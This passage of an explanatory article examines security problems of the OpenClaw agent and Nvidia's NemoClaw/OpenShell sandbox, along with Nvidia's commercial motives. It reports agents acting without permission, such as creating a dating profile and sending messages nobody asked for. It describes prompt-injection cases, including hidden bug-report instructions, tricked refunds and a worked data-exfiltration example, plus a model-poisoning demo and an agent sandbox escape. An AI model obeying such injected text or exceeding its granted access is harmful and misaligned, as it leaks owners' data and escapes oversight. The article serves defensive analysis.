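In another case from February, a computer science student named Jack Luo found that his agent had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site, and was screening possible matches. He had told it to explore what it could do and join sites for agents, but hadn't asked for a dating profile. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*, collected similar stories from Reddit. One owner's agent got stuck repeating a failed task overnight and used about 2 million tokens in six hours. Another began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission.

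### What owners and developers report

In a study published in October, Akhond and colleagues used two language models to search more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July for security concerns. They checked the 1,218 candidates by hand and kept 162, then added 180 issues from OpenClaw's GitHub page that described a specific security concern. In these 342 reports, they identified 521 instances of known types of software weakness.

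| Type of weakness | Share of the 521 |
|---|---|
| Access control, such as open gateways or overly broad permissions | 35.3% |
| Exposure of sensitive data | 18.4% |
| Injection, including prompt injection | 16.7% |
| Unsafe execution, such as malicious skills | 11.7% |
| Poorly protected passwords and keys | 6.7% |
| Network, resource use and monitoring | 11.2% |

The researchers didn't test whether anyone could exploit the weaknesses, and a single post could count several times, so the percentages show what people report, which may differ from what does the most damage. Still, the largest group is ordinary access problems that owners can do something about. Reddit users seem to agree, as 27 per cent of the 543 suggestions that Akhond and colleagues found in the comments were about limiting access, for example by giving the agent its own GitHub token that can only propose changes. Another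 17 per cent were about isolating the agent from the rest of the computer.

Many of the worst failures involved several weaknesses at once. For example, a password in a text file is at greater risk if the agent also reads hostile web pages, which do little harm to an agent with no private files.

### Default settings and responsibility

OpenClaw's maintainers describe its defaults as "conservative" in *Security*, the main security page of the documentation, and list some exceptions. That is fair for the rules on who can talk to the agent, but much less so for the rules on what the agent can do.

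| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Connections to the Gateway | Same computer only; container images (ready-made packages often used on servers) open it to the network |
| Direct messages from strangers | A pairing code on most channels |
| Group chats | Approved groups only, usually when someone mentions the agent |
| Some workplace chat services | Every member of the workspace is trusted |
| Outgoing messages | An agent with the messaging tool can write to other conversations and services |
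| Sandbox | Off, so tools run directly on the owner's computer |

TechSpot confirmed that the sandbox was still off by default in version 2.0, released in August. Turning it on would limit the damage an agent could do to files and programs on the computer, though the maintainers warn in OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* that it is "not a perfect security boundary". It does little to protect outside accounts the agent has permission to use. Nine of the 12 scenarios in *Your Agent, Their Asset* involved Gmail, Stripe or sending email, and a sandboxed agent could still carry them out if it kept that access.

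Version 2.0 did fix other problems. When the agent requests a password, OpenClaw keeps it out of the chat and the model's prompt. A one-time approval for a scheduled job expires if the job's behaviour changes. The installer also stops a network installation that would let anyone access OpenClaw without logging in, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*.

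The maintainers hold the owner responsible for safe configuration. In January, an early version of OpenClaw's *Security* (2026) said that no "perfectly secure" set-up exists and that owners should decide deliberately who can talk to the agent and what it can touch. The maintainers' security policy assumes one trusted operator for each Gateway. They don't treat a report as a vulnerability if it shows only that commands run on the owner's computer when the sandbox is off, because this is "documented default behavior". In February, they also usually closed reports of prompt injection that didn't get past any of OpenClaw's own barriers.

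This policy has some logic. An owner who lets an agent run any command has accepted the risk that it will run a harmful one, and the maintainers can't fix a weakness that all current language models share. But a risky default is still a problem even when it is documented, because the policy works only if owners understand what they have allowed. Eykholt and colleagues found that OpenClaw's permissions applied at several levels, with complicated rules about which took precedence, so even careful owners could easily get them wrong.

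Commercial developers have taken a similar position. The IBM team ran two penetration tests, one of them on an assistant that fixes bugs on GitHub. Its developers argued that by assigning it a problem, users "are consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". The testers showed that an outsider could run commands on the company's servers by hiding instructions in a bug report where a human reviewer wouldn't see them, so human approval gave little protection. The security company Trend Micro likewise considers OpenClaw's risks common to all agents, but thinks its broad permissions and lasting memory amplify them.

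### Warnings and restrictions

In January a maintainer known as Shadow warned on Discord that if you can't use a command line, "this is far too dangerous of a project for you to ...". Seven months later, version 2.0 made OpenClaw much easier for those people to install. OpenClaw's announcement post described the simpler set-up at length and mentioned security once, in a list of changes. The easier installer reduces some configuration mistakes, but it also brings in users who are less likely to know that the sandbox exists.

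China's government began restricting OpenClaw before Huang's keynote. On 11 March, the day people queued at Baidu for help installing it, The Business Times reported that the authorities were restricting its use on office computers at banks, state agencies and state-owned companies. Officials were worried about data leaks, unauthorised data deletion and energy use. Meanwhile, local governments in several technology and manufacturing centres were announcing support for businesses built on OpenClaw. The two policies can be reconciled, since the restrictions kept the agent away from the state's most sensitive information and left private companies free to experiment with it.

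## How NemoClaw and OpenShell restrict an agent

OpenShell runs all of OpenClaw in a sandbox and checks the files the agent opens and the connections it makes against written rules. The checks happen outside the model, so a hidden instruction that misleads the agent doesn't change what the rules allow. This is much safer than an ordinary OpenClaw installation, where the sandbox is off. But the rules cover only files, programs and destinations, so if they allow messages to a destination, they allow harmful ones as well as harmless ones. The software is also unfinished. Huang called it "enterprise ready" in March, but Nvidia still described it as an early preview in October.

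### What the install command sets up

The command downloads and runs a script from Nvidia's website. The script installs OpenClaw unless the user names another harness. People can also use OpenShell without NemoClaw, for example to confine a programming agent such as Claude Code.

NemoClaw did less at launch. Nvidia's *Overview* of the first version describes a small plugin that moved OpenClaw into an OpenShell sandbox. The plugin sent the agent's model calls to a Nemotron model in Nvidia's cloud, to Nvidia's NIM model server running locally, or to the open source server vLLM.

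According to Nvidia's *NemoClaw Architecture Overview*, the installer now works from a blueprint, a versioned package containing the sandbox's files, its first network rules and its model settings. Installation has five stages:

1. NemoClaw checks whether the computer is suitable and stops if it finds a serious problem.
2. It selects the blueprint, checks that the versions are compatible and verifies the blueprint's digest, a fingerprint calculated from its contents.
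3. It checks the user's choice of model provider, the credentials and the agent's settings.
4. It works out what it needs to create, such as the sandbox and the network rules, and has OpenShell create it.
5. It records its progress so that the user can resume after an interruption.

Nvidia asks for at least four virtual processors, 8 GB of memory and 20 GB of free disk space. Running the model locally can take far more. The experimental set-up for one Nemotron model needs a DGX Spark with 128 GB of memory, and the installer rejects machines with 64 GB.

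A finished installation has five main parts. Nvidia calls OpenShell's control program a gateway, but it is separate from OpenClaw's Gateway, which runs inside the sandbox.

| Part | Where it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| NemoClaw's command-line program | Outside the sandbox | Installs, configures and repairs the rest |
| OpenShell's control program | Outside the sandbox | Creates sandboxes and stores the rules and real credentials |
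| Supervisor | Outside the sandbox | Decides whether each connection may go ahead |
| OpenClaw | Inside the sandbox | Runs the agent, with its Gateway, plugins, skills and tools |
| Language model | A provider's servers, or a model server on the owner's machine | Chooses the agent's next step |

One weakness of OpenClaw's own sandbox is that it covers tools but leaves plugins running in the Gateway. NemoClaw puts all of OpenClaw inside a sandbox, so a malicious plugin faces the same limits as any command the agent runs. The plugin can still reach whatever else is in that sandbox, including the agent's memory.

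### The five controls

The operator, usually the owner on a personal machine, writes the rules in a text file. Nvidia's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* gives the default for each control and the risk of relaxing it.

| Control | What OpenShell checks | Default rule | What happens on refusal | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processes | Requests to the kernel from programs in the sandbox | No administrator rights, and no use of certain dangerous functions | The request fails | Nobody can unblock the dangerous functions; the operator can choose a different ordinary account for a new sandbox |
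| Files | Attempts to read or change a file | System folders are read-only, the working and temporary folders are writable, and the rest is closed | The kernel denies access | The operator, by replacing the sandbox |
| Network | Outgoing connections and the programs that open them | Nothing may connect | The connection fails and the operator sees a request for approval | The operator, while the agent runs |
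| Credentials | Requests that need a password or key | The real key goes only to approved destinations | The agent has only a useless placeholder | The operator, while the agent runs |
| Model calls | Requests to a language model | No access until the operator sets up a provider | The call fails | The operator, while the agent runs |

These are OpenShell's own defaults. NemoClaw's blueprint adds the entries that OpenClaw needs to work.

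### Processes and files

Linux gives the administrator account, known as root, almost unlimited power over a machine. OpenShell runs the agent under an ordinary account and rejects any configuration that would run it as root. It also blocks 21 system calls outright using seccomp, a Linux feature that can refuse particular calls. These include calls for attaching a new file system and for reading another process's memory, both of which can help an attacker break out of a sandbox.

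The supervisor confirms that these limits are in place before the agent starts. If the sandbox loses contact with the supervisor, it freezes the agent, then shuts it down if contact doesn't resume in time. A supervisor crash therefore interrupts the agent's work but doesn't remove the limits.

OpenShell restricts file access with Landlock, another Linux feature, which limits a process to a list of folders. The owner's documents aren't in the sandbox unless somebody puts them there.

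By default, OpenShell starts even if it can't apply one of the operator's additional file rules, and it records a high-severity warning. An operator who doesn't read the logs could wrongly assume the rule is in force. OpenShell always enforces a basic set of rules that protects its own private files, and won't start without them. A stricter setting makes it refuse to start if any file rule can't be applied, and Nvidia recommends this setting when every file rule must be enforced.

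The operator can't change file rules while the agent is running. Nvidia's *Policy Schema Reference* classes them as static, so changing them requires destroying the sandbox and creating a new one. This is inconvenient, though NemoClaw can move the agent's home folder to the new sandbox. The restriction also prevents anyone from hastily widening the agent's file access during a job.

### Network destinations

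Each entry on the list of permitted destinations names a host, a port and the programs that may connect to it. OpenShell takes a fingerprint of an approved program when it first encounters the file and refuses the connection if the file later changes, so an attacker can't swap in a different program under the same name. The check is looser if the operator approves OpenClaw itself, because a rule can also cover the programs that an approved program starts.

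The agent can't bypass the list by ignoring its network settings. When it runs in Docker, which runs software in isolated containers, the agent's container has no network connection. The agent can reach the network only through a private channel to the supervisor, which opens approved connections for it.

When the supervisor refuses a destination, the operator can approve it from a terminal. The approval lasts until someone destroys the sandbox. Agents can also propose new network rules. Nvidia's *Architecture* explains that OpenShell checks these proposals with formal verification, which uses logic to work out what a rule would allow instead of trying examples. If a rule would let the agent use credentials with a new host, for instance, a person has to review it.

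The weakest default concerns what an approved program may send. Unless the operator adds more detailed rules, the program can send any type of request to a web service on the list, including one to delete data. Even with detailed rules, OpenShell starts in "audit" mode, logging forbidden requests but still forwarding them until the operator switches to "enforce" mode. Nvidia advises running in audit mode first because untested rules can break the agent's work. That is reasonable advice for an engineer setting up a system, but if someone writes a read-only rule and never switches modes, OpenShell will still forward requests that change or delete data.

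### Credentials

OpenShell stores most passwords and keys outside the sandbox and gives the agent placeholders. When the agent uses a placeholder in a request to an approved service, the supervisor decrypts the request, inserts the real key and forwards it. The placeholder doesn't work anywhere else, so a misled agent can't reveal the key.

However, WhatsApp login data can stay inside the sandbox after the owner links the account by scanning a QR code. This lets the connection survive maintenance.

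Hiding a key also doesn't stop the agent from misusing the account. If an operator had approved Stripe and its refund function, OpenShell would have added the real key to the refund requests that Wang and colleagues tricked their agent into making, just as it would to legitimate ones.

### Model calls and the privacy router

At launch, OpenShell intercepted model calls separately from other traffic. The agent sent them to an address that existed only inside the sandbox, where the privacy router received them. According to Nvidia's *About Inference Routing*, the router removed any credentials the agent had attached, added the real ones and sent the request to the model the operator had configured. If the agent tried to contact an outside model provider directly, OpenShell applied its ordinary network rules.

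In the documented design, the operator's configuration determines where the "privacy router" sends prompts, although the name suggests that it reads each prompt and keeps confidential ones local. If the operator has chosen a local model, prompts stay on the owner's machine, and Nvidia promotes this arrangement for sensitive material. If the operator has chosen a cloud model, its provider receives the prompts. Nvidia now also offers a model router for people who want to combine local and cloud models.

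Nvidia has since moved many new installations off the shared route. According to Nvidia's *Release Notes*, the change began with its own hosted models in version 0.0.132 and extended to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Gemini and others in 0.0.133. Each new sandbox now has its own connection to a provider. The agent calls the provider's normal address, and OpenShell allows only approved destinations and types of request. A company could therefore give its personnel agent a local model and its marketing agent a cloud one. Older sandboxes and some other set-ups still use the shared route.

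Nvidia has changed its description of OpenShell to match. In May, Nvidia listed four layers of protection, covering files, processes, the network and model calls. The current list has provider credentials instead of model calls.

### A blocked transfer and a permitted one

Suppose a company's agent reads a sales folder every Friday and posts a summary to an internal reporting service. The operator has made the folder readable and allowed the agent to contact only a local model and the reporting service. One week, a customer's order form contains hidden instructions to upload the company's customer list to a file-sharing site.

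1. OpenClaw opens the order form. Landlock allows this, and the form's text goes into the model's prompt.
2. The model follows the hidden text and requests a command to upload the customer list.
3. OpenClaw runs the command, which tries to look up the file-sharing site's network address. The sandbox intercepts the lookup and identifies the program that made it.
4. The sandbox passes the lookup to the supervisor, which finds no rule permitting the site and refuses.
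5. The upload fails, and the operator sees the blocked request.

The customer list stays in the company unless the operator approves the site by mistake. OpenClaw's default settings would not have stopped the upload in this example.

Suppose the reporting service is also open to outside distributors, and the hidden text contains an instruction to include every customer's negotiated discount in the agent's Friday summary. The agent is allowed to read the sales folder, where the discounts are stored, and to contact the reporting service. It posts the summary with the same program as always, so OpenShell allows the post, and the distributors learn what their competitors pay.

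Stricter rules would help only a little. The operator could limit the agent to posting new summaries, which would stop it from deleting old ones, but the agent could still include the discounts in a new summary. Keeping the discounts out of the folder would prevent this, as would having an employee read each summary before it goes out. Nvidia acknowledges the general problem in its security guidance: "Each allowed endpoint is a potential data exfiltration path."

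The problem is worse for an agent that handles email, because it needs access to a mail provider, and approving that one destination lets it write to anyone. The invoice agent could still send payroll data to a supposed supplier under OpenShell if it had access to both the payroll file and the mail account. NemoClaw lets a company narrow each ability Huang warned about, but an email assistant still has to read private information and write to outsiders.

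### Huang on least privilege

These rules follow the principle of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. Huang explained it in London in mid-October with a cooking example. Moore (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang hails OpenClaw as helping the future of robotics*, summarized it as "why you don't need a chainsaw to make an omelet". In a fuller version from DoNews, a Chinese news site, a robot frying an egg gets access to the pan but not the chainsaw. The DoNews report is AI-generated and wrongly calls OpenClaw an AI model, so the details may not be exact.

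The example suits an agent that doesn't need dangerous tools to do its job. An agent that summarises sales figures doesn't need the payroll system, so the operator can withhold access to it. But a robot can also start a fire with the pan it needs to cook. Similarly, an agent that answers email can do harm through the mail account, but it can't do its job without that account.

In an interview during the same trip, Huang compared agents to websites. In the early days of the web, visiting a malicious site could infect a computer, until browsers began running sites in isolation. Huang wanted the same for agents, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants 'no incidents' of AI cybersecurity* (Nolan, 2026). He said he was "willing to accept no incidents of cybersecurity" and thought better containment and monitoring could have prevented every incident so far.

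OpenShell applies much the same idea as browser isolation, which worked very well against infected web pages. But browser isolation never stopped people from typing their passwords into fake banking sites, because the browser was doing what its user had asked. Agents have a similar weakness, and they need far more access to private data than a web page does. Containment can also fail outright. Nolan mentions that a group of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a training sandbox a few months earlier and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

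Monitoring might catch some harmful actions that the rules permit. DoNews reported that Huang also wanted real-time monitoring that would raise an alarm and restrict an agent when it misbehaved. EconoTimes' *Jensen Huang Calls for Stronger AI-Agent Safeguards at GTC Washington, D.C.* reported that on 2 December he again called for minimum permissions and continuous monitoring, and also for adversarial tests in simulated environments. In the sales example, though, the monitoring system would have to detect that the discounts didn't belong in the summary, which requires a judgement about the company's business that can't be made from a list of permitted destinations.

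### Security flaws and outside tests

In a test of NemoClaw, the security firm Oasis Security changed how an agent's model behaved without touching the sandboxed agent. It used CVE-2026-65105, a flaw in how NemoClaw set up Ollama, a program that runs language models locally. NemoClaw left Ollama open to other computers on the network, and Ollama doesn't require a password, according to eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026).

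The researchers built a web page that reached Ollama through a visitor's browser and altered the template that formats every message before it reaches the model. The instructions they added persisted across conversations and worked even when the agent supplied different standing instructions. OpenShell's rules on the agent offered no protection because the model server was outside the sandbox.

Nvidia disclosed the flaw on 25 August and rated its severity 8.1 out of 10. The rating includes the possible loss of confidential data and of service, but lists no effect on integrity, meaning unauthorised changes. That is hard to reconcile with a demonstration in which the researchers changed the model's behaviour.

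Nvidia lists version 0.0.25 both as affected and as containing the fix, so eSecurity Planet advises administrators to check for the specific code change. Nvidia had reached version 0.0.138 by October, so 0.0.25 was probably old by August, and people who updated regularly may have had the fix for some time. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-65105* names only NemoClaw for Linux. NemoClaw also runs on Windows through Microsoft's Linux subsystem, and it is unclear from the entry whether those installations were vulnerable. The entry puts the estimated chance of attackers exploiting the flaw in the near future at only 0.3 per cent.

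Nvidia has also had to repair other parts of the package. In May, the UAE Cyber Security Council's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) reported updates for flaws that could let an attacker obtain information through prompt injection or by tricking a server into making requests for them. Another flaw, disclosed on the same day as the Ollama one, was in the installation scripts. They could download code without checking whether anyone had altered it, according to stack.watch's *NVIDIA NemoClaw Linux Install Script Lacks Integrity, May Allow Code Exec* (2026). *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026), from the Canadian government's Cyber Centre, also covered OpenShell.

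Frequent fixes are normal for new software and show that people are examining it. But fixing individual flaws doesn't address the lack of separation between tools that Pirch and colleagues found in NemoClaw. OpenShell puts a barrier around the whole agent, so a malicious web page and a confidential file can still end up in the same prompt.

### "Enterprise ready" and "early preview"

Nvidia's written descriptions were much more cautious than Huang's keynote. A copy of the early documentation on Mintlify, a service that hosts software manuals, calls NemoClaw "alpha software" and "not yet production-ready". At the end of May, Nvidia's *NemoClaw for OpenClaw* described NemoClaw and OpenShell as in early preview. In October, the release notes for version 0.0.138 still described NemoClaw as in early preview, and said the preview had begun on 16 March, the day of the keynote.

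"Enterprise ready" normally means that a company can rely on the product now, but Nvidia's engineers were telling users that it could change without notice. Because of later changes, people who set up some local models in earlier versions can no longer rebuild those sandboxes and have to back up their data and start again. Huang may have meant that the design has what a large company would need, such as central rules and human approval, which is a fair description of OpenShell.

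On its current product page, Nvidia omits the preview label and promotes NemoClaw as a way to move from a prototype to "governed deployment". Nvidia also says there that Cadence, which makes chip-design software, cut one kind of design check from weeks to hours. That suggests the agents are useful to at least one large company, though it isn't a test of their security. Checking a chip design also probably involves mostly internal files and services, so a short list of permitted destinations is easier to write than it would be for an agent handling someone's email.

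## Why Nvidia supports software it does not own

Nvidia earns nothing when someone installs OpenClaw, but it earns a great deal when people run AI models, and an agent runs them far more than a chatbot does. That gives the company a strong reason to promote agents, but a much weaker one to promote OpenClaw in particular. Nvidia has also published figures for how much agents increase demand, but it doesn't explain how it derived them, and taken together they are well above what researchers have measured.

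### Free software and paid chips

OpenClaw is free, and everyone who uses it needs a model, which has to run on somebody's chips. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains when more people use OpenClaw, even though it doesn't own the software. Economists call products that people use together complements if a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other. A hotel owner on an island, for example, gains when flights there get cheaper.

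In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of nearly 75 per cent. Data centres brought in about 93 per cent of the revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At that margin, Nvidia can afford to give away a package such as NemoClaw if doing so raises chip sales even slightly.

Nvidia earns money from OpenClaw users indirectly. A user pays a model company for tokens, and that company or its cloud provider buys more GPUs if demand keeps growing. Some of the spending doesn't reach Nvidia, because a request to Google's Gemini may run on Google's own chips, and an owner who runs a small model on a Mac mini has bought the hardware from Apple.

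### The 100-fold and 1,000-fold figures

In its blog post on OpenClaw for organisations, Nvidia writes that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, increased token use 100-fold over earlier generative AI, and that agents that run continuously raised demand by "another 1,000x over reasoning AI". Multiplied together, these figures mean a continuous agent uses 100,000 times as many tokens as an early chatbot. The post doesn't explain where either number comes from, or whether it applies to a task, a user or the whole industry.

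Huang gave another figure at the Morgan Stanley conference, where he said agents had raised token use 1,000-fold, as Zuhair reported. In the keynote he estimated that the computing needed for a piece of work had grown 10,000-fold in two years and that usage had "probably" grown 100-fold, which makes a millionfold increase in total demand. He supported this by saying, "It is the feeling that we all have," according to Nvidia's transcript. These figures are rough impressions of a very large increase rather than measurements.

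The best measurements of how many tokens agents use come from programming. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 real software problems, four times each. On average, an agent used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a model answering a single coding question without tools, and 1,200 times as many as a conversation about code.

The measured ratio of 3,500 appears to support Nvidia's 1,000-fold figure, but the single questions in that comparison were short exercises and may have needed much less reasoning than the work Nvidia had in mind. The comparison with chat is more useful because it covers both of Nvidia's steps, from a chatbot to an agent. Nvidia's ratio for those two steps is 100,000, about 80 times the measured ratio of 1,200. An agent that works all day could account for some of the difference by doing many tasks, but Nvidia's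 figure would then reflect how much work people give the agent as well as how many tokens each task takes.

Most of the extra tokens are input, meaning text given to the model, because the harness sends the whole history back at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the prompt is 100,000 tokens long by step 50, and the model has processed about 2.6 million input tokens in total. At 100 steps the total is about 10 million, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the tokens. Providers can use caching, which stores processed text for reuse, so a 1,000-fold rise in tokens doesn't require 1,000 times as many chips.

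Token use also varies greatly by model. *GABench* (2026), a set of tests on analysing networks of connected data, gave six models the same harness and tools. On machine learning tasks, Gemini 3 Flash read an average of 492,259 tokens and DeepSeek V4 Pro read 56,786. Averages across the models ranged from about 100,000 to 193,000 input tokens, depending on the type of task. If a chatbot exchange takes 1,000 tokens, these tasks take about 100 to 200 times as many, which is a large increase but far less than 100,000 times.

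Some of this use is waste. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?*, had a language model mark places where an agent repeated itself, fetched the same information twice or padded its text. They could remove 41 to 46 per cent of the agent's reasoning as it worked, with little loss of performance on two sets of tests. Reasoning is only part of the total, so the bill would fall by less. They also ran one model in five harnesses, including OpenClaw, and found that the harnesses wasted tokens in different ways.

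Better harnesses could therefore reduce the number of tokens per task. Nvidia would still gain if the lower cost led people to give agents much more work, but a forecast that multiplies current token use per agent by the future number of agents doesn't account for the reduction in tokens per task.

### What a day of heartbeats costs

An OpenClaw agent's heartbeat checks use tokens even when nothing needs attention. OpenClaw's documentation page *Heartbeat* gives the default interval as 30 minutes, or 48 checks a day. It lists about 100,000 tokens for a check that includes the full conversation history and about 2,000 to 5,000 for one that starts in a fresh session.

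The prices below are for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which costs $3 per million input tokens according to *Heartbeat System*, an unofficial guide to OpenClaw. They exclude caching discounts and the cost of output, which is small because an agent with nothing to report writes only a word or two.

| | Full conversation | Fresh session |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per check | 100,000 | 2,000–5,000 |
| Tokens per day | 4.8 million | 96,000–240,000 |
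| Cost per day | $14.40 | $0.29–$0.72 |
| Cost per 30 days | $432 | $8.64–$21.60 |

Each check includes the full conversation by default, though a new owner won't have 100,000 tokens of history for a while. *Heartbeat System* estimates a cost of $3 to $8 a day for the same model, which would mean roughly 21,000 to 56,000 tokens per check. People who connect OpenClaw through a Claude subscription get hourly checks by default, which halves the number of checks.

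For comparison, someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day, at 1,000 tokens each, uses 10,000 tokens. The idle agent uses 480 times as many with its full history and 10 to 24 times as many in fresh sessions. This 20- to 50-fold difference comes from one setting that most owners have probably never looked at.

OpenClaw itself isn't important to Nvidia's sales, even with the expensive setting. A million agents checking in with full histories would cost their owners about $5.3 billion a year, and only part of that would reach Nvidia, which now takes in more than $115 billion a quarter. With fresh sessions, the owners would pay between $105 million and $263 million a year.

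A million is a guess, though a reasonable one given the download figures. OpenClaw's announcement of its foundation mentioned "4.5 million new claws being born every week", a rate that would soon make a million far too low. But that figure probably isn't a count of new agents, because it is very close to the program's weekly downloads.

### Half an engineer's pay in tokens

The larger opportunity is in paid work. In the keynote, Huang imagined giving every Nvidia engineer an annual token budget worth about half their base pay, on top of that pay, so that they could be "amplified" tenfold. He said job candidates in Silicon Valley were already asking how many tokens came with a position.

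Huang put base pay at "a few hundred thousand dollars". An engineer on $300,000 would get $150,000 in tokens, or $600 for each of 250 working days. At the Sonnet 4.5 price, that buys 50 billion input tokens a year, about 200 million per working day. The same money could instead keep 28 idle agents with full histories running day and night. The real token total would be lower because output tokens cost five times as much, but agents use far more input tokens than output tokens.

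The budget could make sense for an employer even without Huang's tenfold improvement. It raises the engineer's cost from $300,000 to $450,000, so the engineer would need to produce 50 per cent more to justify it, assuming pay is a fair measure of the work's value. But spending the money doesn't ensure that increase. When Bai and colleagues compared repeated runs on the same problem, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest runs to the next cheapest and then levelled off. In the most expensive runs, agents often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly.

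A million engineers with this budget would spend $150 billion a year on tokens. Huang linked this spending to his own business, telling the audience that the tokens would come from "AI factories", his term for data centres, which Nvidia and its partners build. An employer setting a token budget should consider that the person recommending it sells the equipment that makes the tokens.

### CUDA and OpenClaw

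Huang's account of CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, helps explain his interest in free software. Nvidia put CUDA on the graphics cards it sold to gamers, long before most of them had any use for it. He said the company couldn't afford this at the time and that the expense consumed most of its profits. But it let researchers try deep learning on cards that were already in ordinary computers, and their success created a far bigger market for Nvidia than games.

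CUDA is free to use but made for Nvidia's chips, so each program that depends on it gives users a reason to buy from Nvidia. Huang said that old chips also stay useful because so many programs depend on CUDA, and that cloud prices for Ampere GPUs, which are about six years old, were rising.

OpenClaw can't keep customers on Nvidia chips in the same way. It doesn't need an Nvidia chip, and its users can connect a model that runs on a competitor's. In Huang's account, it is closer to deep learning, a new use of computers that other people invented and that needs a lot of computing power. Nvidia benefits from such uses because CUDA has already made its chips the easiest choice for many companies that run models.

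Huang calls Nvidia "vertically integrated but horizontally open", meaning that it designs the chips, the systems around them and the software libraries that run on them, but fits this technology into other companies' products instead of requiring customers to buy everything from Nvidia. In his example, Nvidia speeds up Google's data software, Snapchat uses that software on Google Cloud, and Google runs it on Nvidia's hardware. He describes the relationship with cloud providers as "essentially us bringing customers to them".

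NemoClaw follows the same pattern, since users can replace both the model and the harness. This makes it more attractive to companies that already have a preferred supplier, and Nvidia can still sell them the hardware. Nvidia is less open with CUDA, its most valuable software, which it has kept for its own chips.

### The trillion-dollar forecast

Huang gave his main sales forecast about an hour before he mentioned OpenClaw. He said that a year earlier, Nvidia had seen $500 billion in orders and very likely demand through 2026 for Blackwell and Rubin, two generations of its AI systems. He now saw "at least $1 trillion" through 2027, which Nvidia's live blog describes as revenue from 2025 through 2027. Huang attributed the growth to inference, and named agents that do productive work as the latest cause.

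Nvidia's sales since then suggest he was, if anything, too cautious. Revenue in the October quarter rose 103 per cent from a year earlier, and data centre revenue rose 110 per cent. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in the next quarter and has raised its growth forecast for the following financial year to about 75 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026).

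Nvidia's revenue for the three quarters from May 2026, including the $130 billion forecast, comes to $342 billion. Growth of 75 per cent on those three quarters would add almost $600 billion the following year, bringing the total to about $940 billion without counting any of 2025 or the first months of 2026. Some of this revenue comes from other products, but data centres account for so much of it that Nvidia should comfortably pass $1 trillion if it meets its own forecast.

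It is much harder to tell how much of this demand comes from agents, because the data centre total combines chips for training models, answering chatbot users, recommending videos and running agents. In March, Huang said that 60 per cent of Nvidia's business came from the five largest cloud companies, which use the chips for all of these purposes. Rapid growth in the use of agents would produce strong sales, but so would a race among AI companies to train bigger models.

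Huang also said Nvidia was "going to be short", meaning that customers would want more chips than it could supply. During the shortage, new demand from agents adds little to Nvidia's sales. That demand matters more for later years, when Nvidia will need buyers for a much larger supply.

### Local machines and Nvidia's own models

Nvidia also wants people to run agents on hardware they own. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia turns OpenClaw into an enterprise platform with NemoClaw*, Nvidia began taking orders for its larger desktop AI computer, the DGX Station, on the day it announced NemoClaw. On its product page, Nvidia argues that always-on agents "need dedicated compute" and lists its laptops, PCs and workstations as places to run them.

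The argument has some merit, since a local model has no charge per token and keeps prompts private. But OpenClaw needs no special hardware when the model runs in the cloud, and many enthusiasts bought Mac minis. The financial motive is also fairly small. Nvidia's sales outside its data centre business, including gaming graphics cards, came to $8.2 billion in the October quarter.

Nvidia's free Nemotron models help its main business more directly. A company that downloads a good model can adapt it to its own field and may run it on Nvidia servers that it owns or rents. Huang presented this as a way for industries and countries to have their own AI. It would also spread Nvidia's sales among more customers.

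Nvidia probably has a defensive reason for wanting that, though Huang didn't give one. A few companies with closed models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, buy or rent enormous amounts of computing power, and large buyers can demand lower prices or develop their own chips. Thousands of smaller customers running open models would have less bargaining power. OpenClaw helps Nvidia because its users can easily switch models.

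### If models become commodities

A product becomes a commodity when buyers see little difference between suppliers' versions and choose mainly by price. CNBC reported in March that OpenClaw had raised fears of this happening to language models, in *OpenClaw’s ChatGPT moment sparks concern that AI models are becoming commodities*. OpenAI and Anthropic were together worth more than $1 trillion at the time, yet an independent programmer had produced the most talked-about AI product of the year. David Hendrickson, who runs a consulting firm, said developers were choosing Chinese models for their agents because the models were good enough and cheaper. Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, thought attention was moving from models to the software around them.

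Jerry Chen, whose firm has invested in Anthropic, replied that the leading closed models were still more powerful than open ones. Later evidence partly supports him. In the security tests on OpenClaw described earlier, some models carried out far more harmful requests than others, even when nobody had tampered with the agent. Price per token is also a poor guide to total cost, because one model can use more than eight times as many tokens as another on the same type of task. Models may be interchangeable for sorting email, but a company that lets an agent issue refunds has good reason to pay more for a safer model.

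Nvidia can do well whether or not AI models become commodities. If they do, low prices should encourage people to use them more, and running them will still require chips. If a few companies stay ahead instead, they will have the money to keep buying GPUs. The danger for Nvidia is a price war that leaves model developers unable to pay for new data centres before the extra use makes up for the lower prices.

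OpenClaw has also helped Nvidia answer doubts about whether ordinary people need AI. CNBC spoke to Jay Goldberg of Seaport Research Partners, the only one of about 70 analysts covering Nvidia who advised selling its shares. He had long argued that AI had no consumer uses. After trying OpenClaw on a Mac mini, he could see the appeal of an agent that would read his children's school emails. He thought Huang had "nailed it" by calling the program an operating system. But he also found OpenClaw "incredibly insecure" and kept his advice to sell.

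### What Nvidia contributes and controls

Nvidia began helping with OpenClaw's code before the keynote. Inshorts reported the project's public thanks in *OpenClaw thanks NVIDIA for lending engineers to solve security issues*. In his post *OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, Steinberger credits Nvidia with contributing "engineering time, security thinking" and work on NemoClaw and OpenShell early on.

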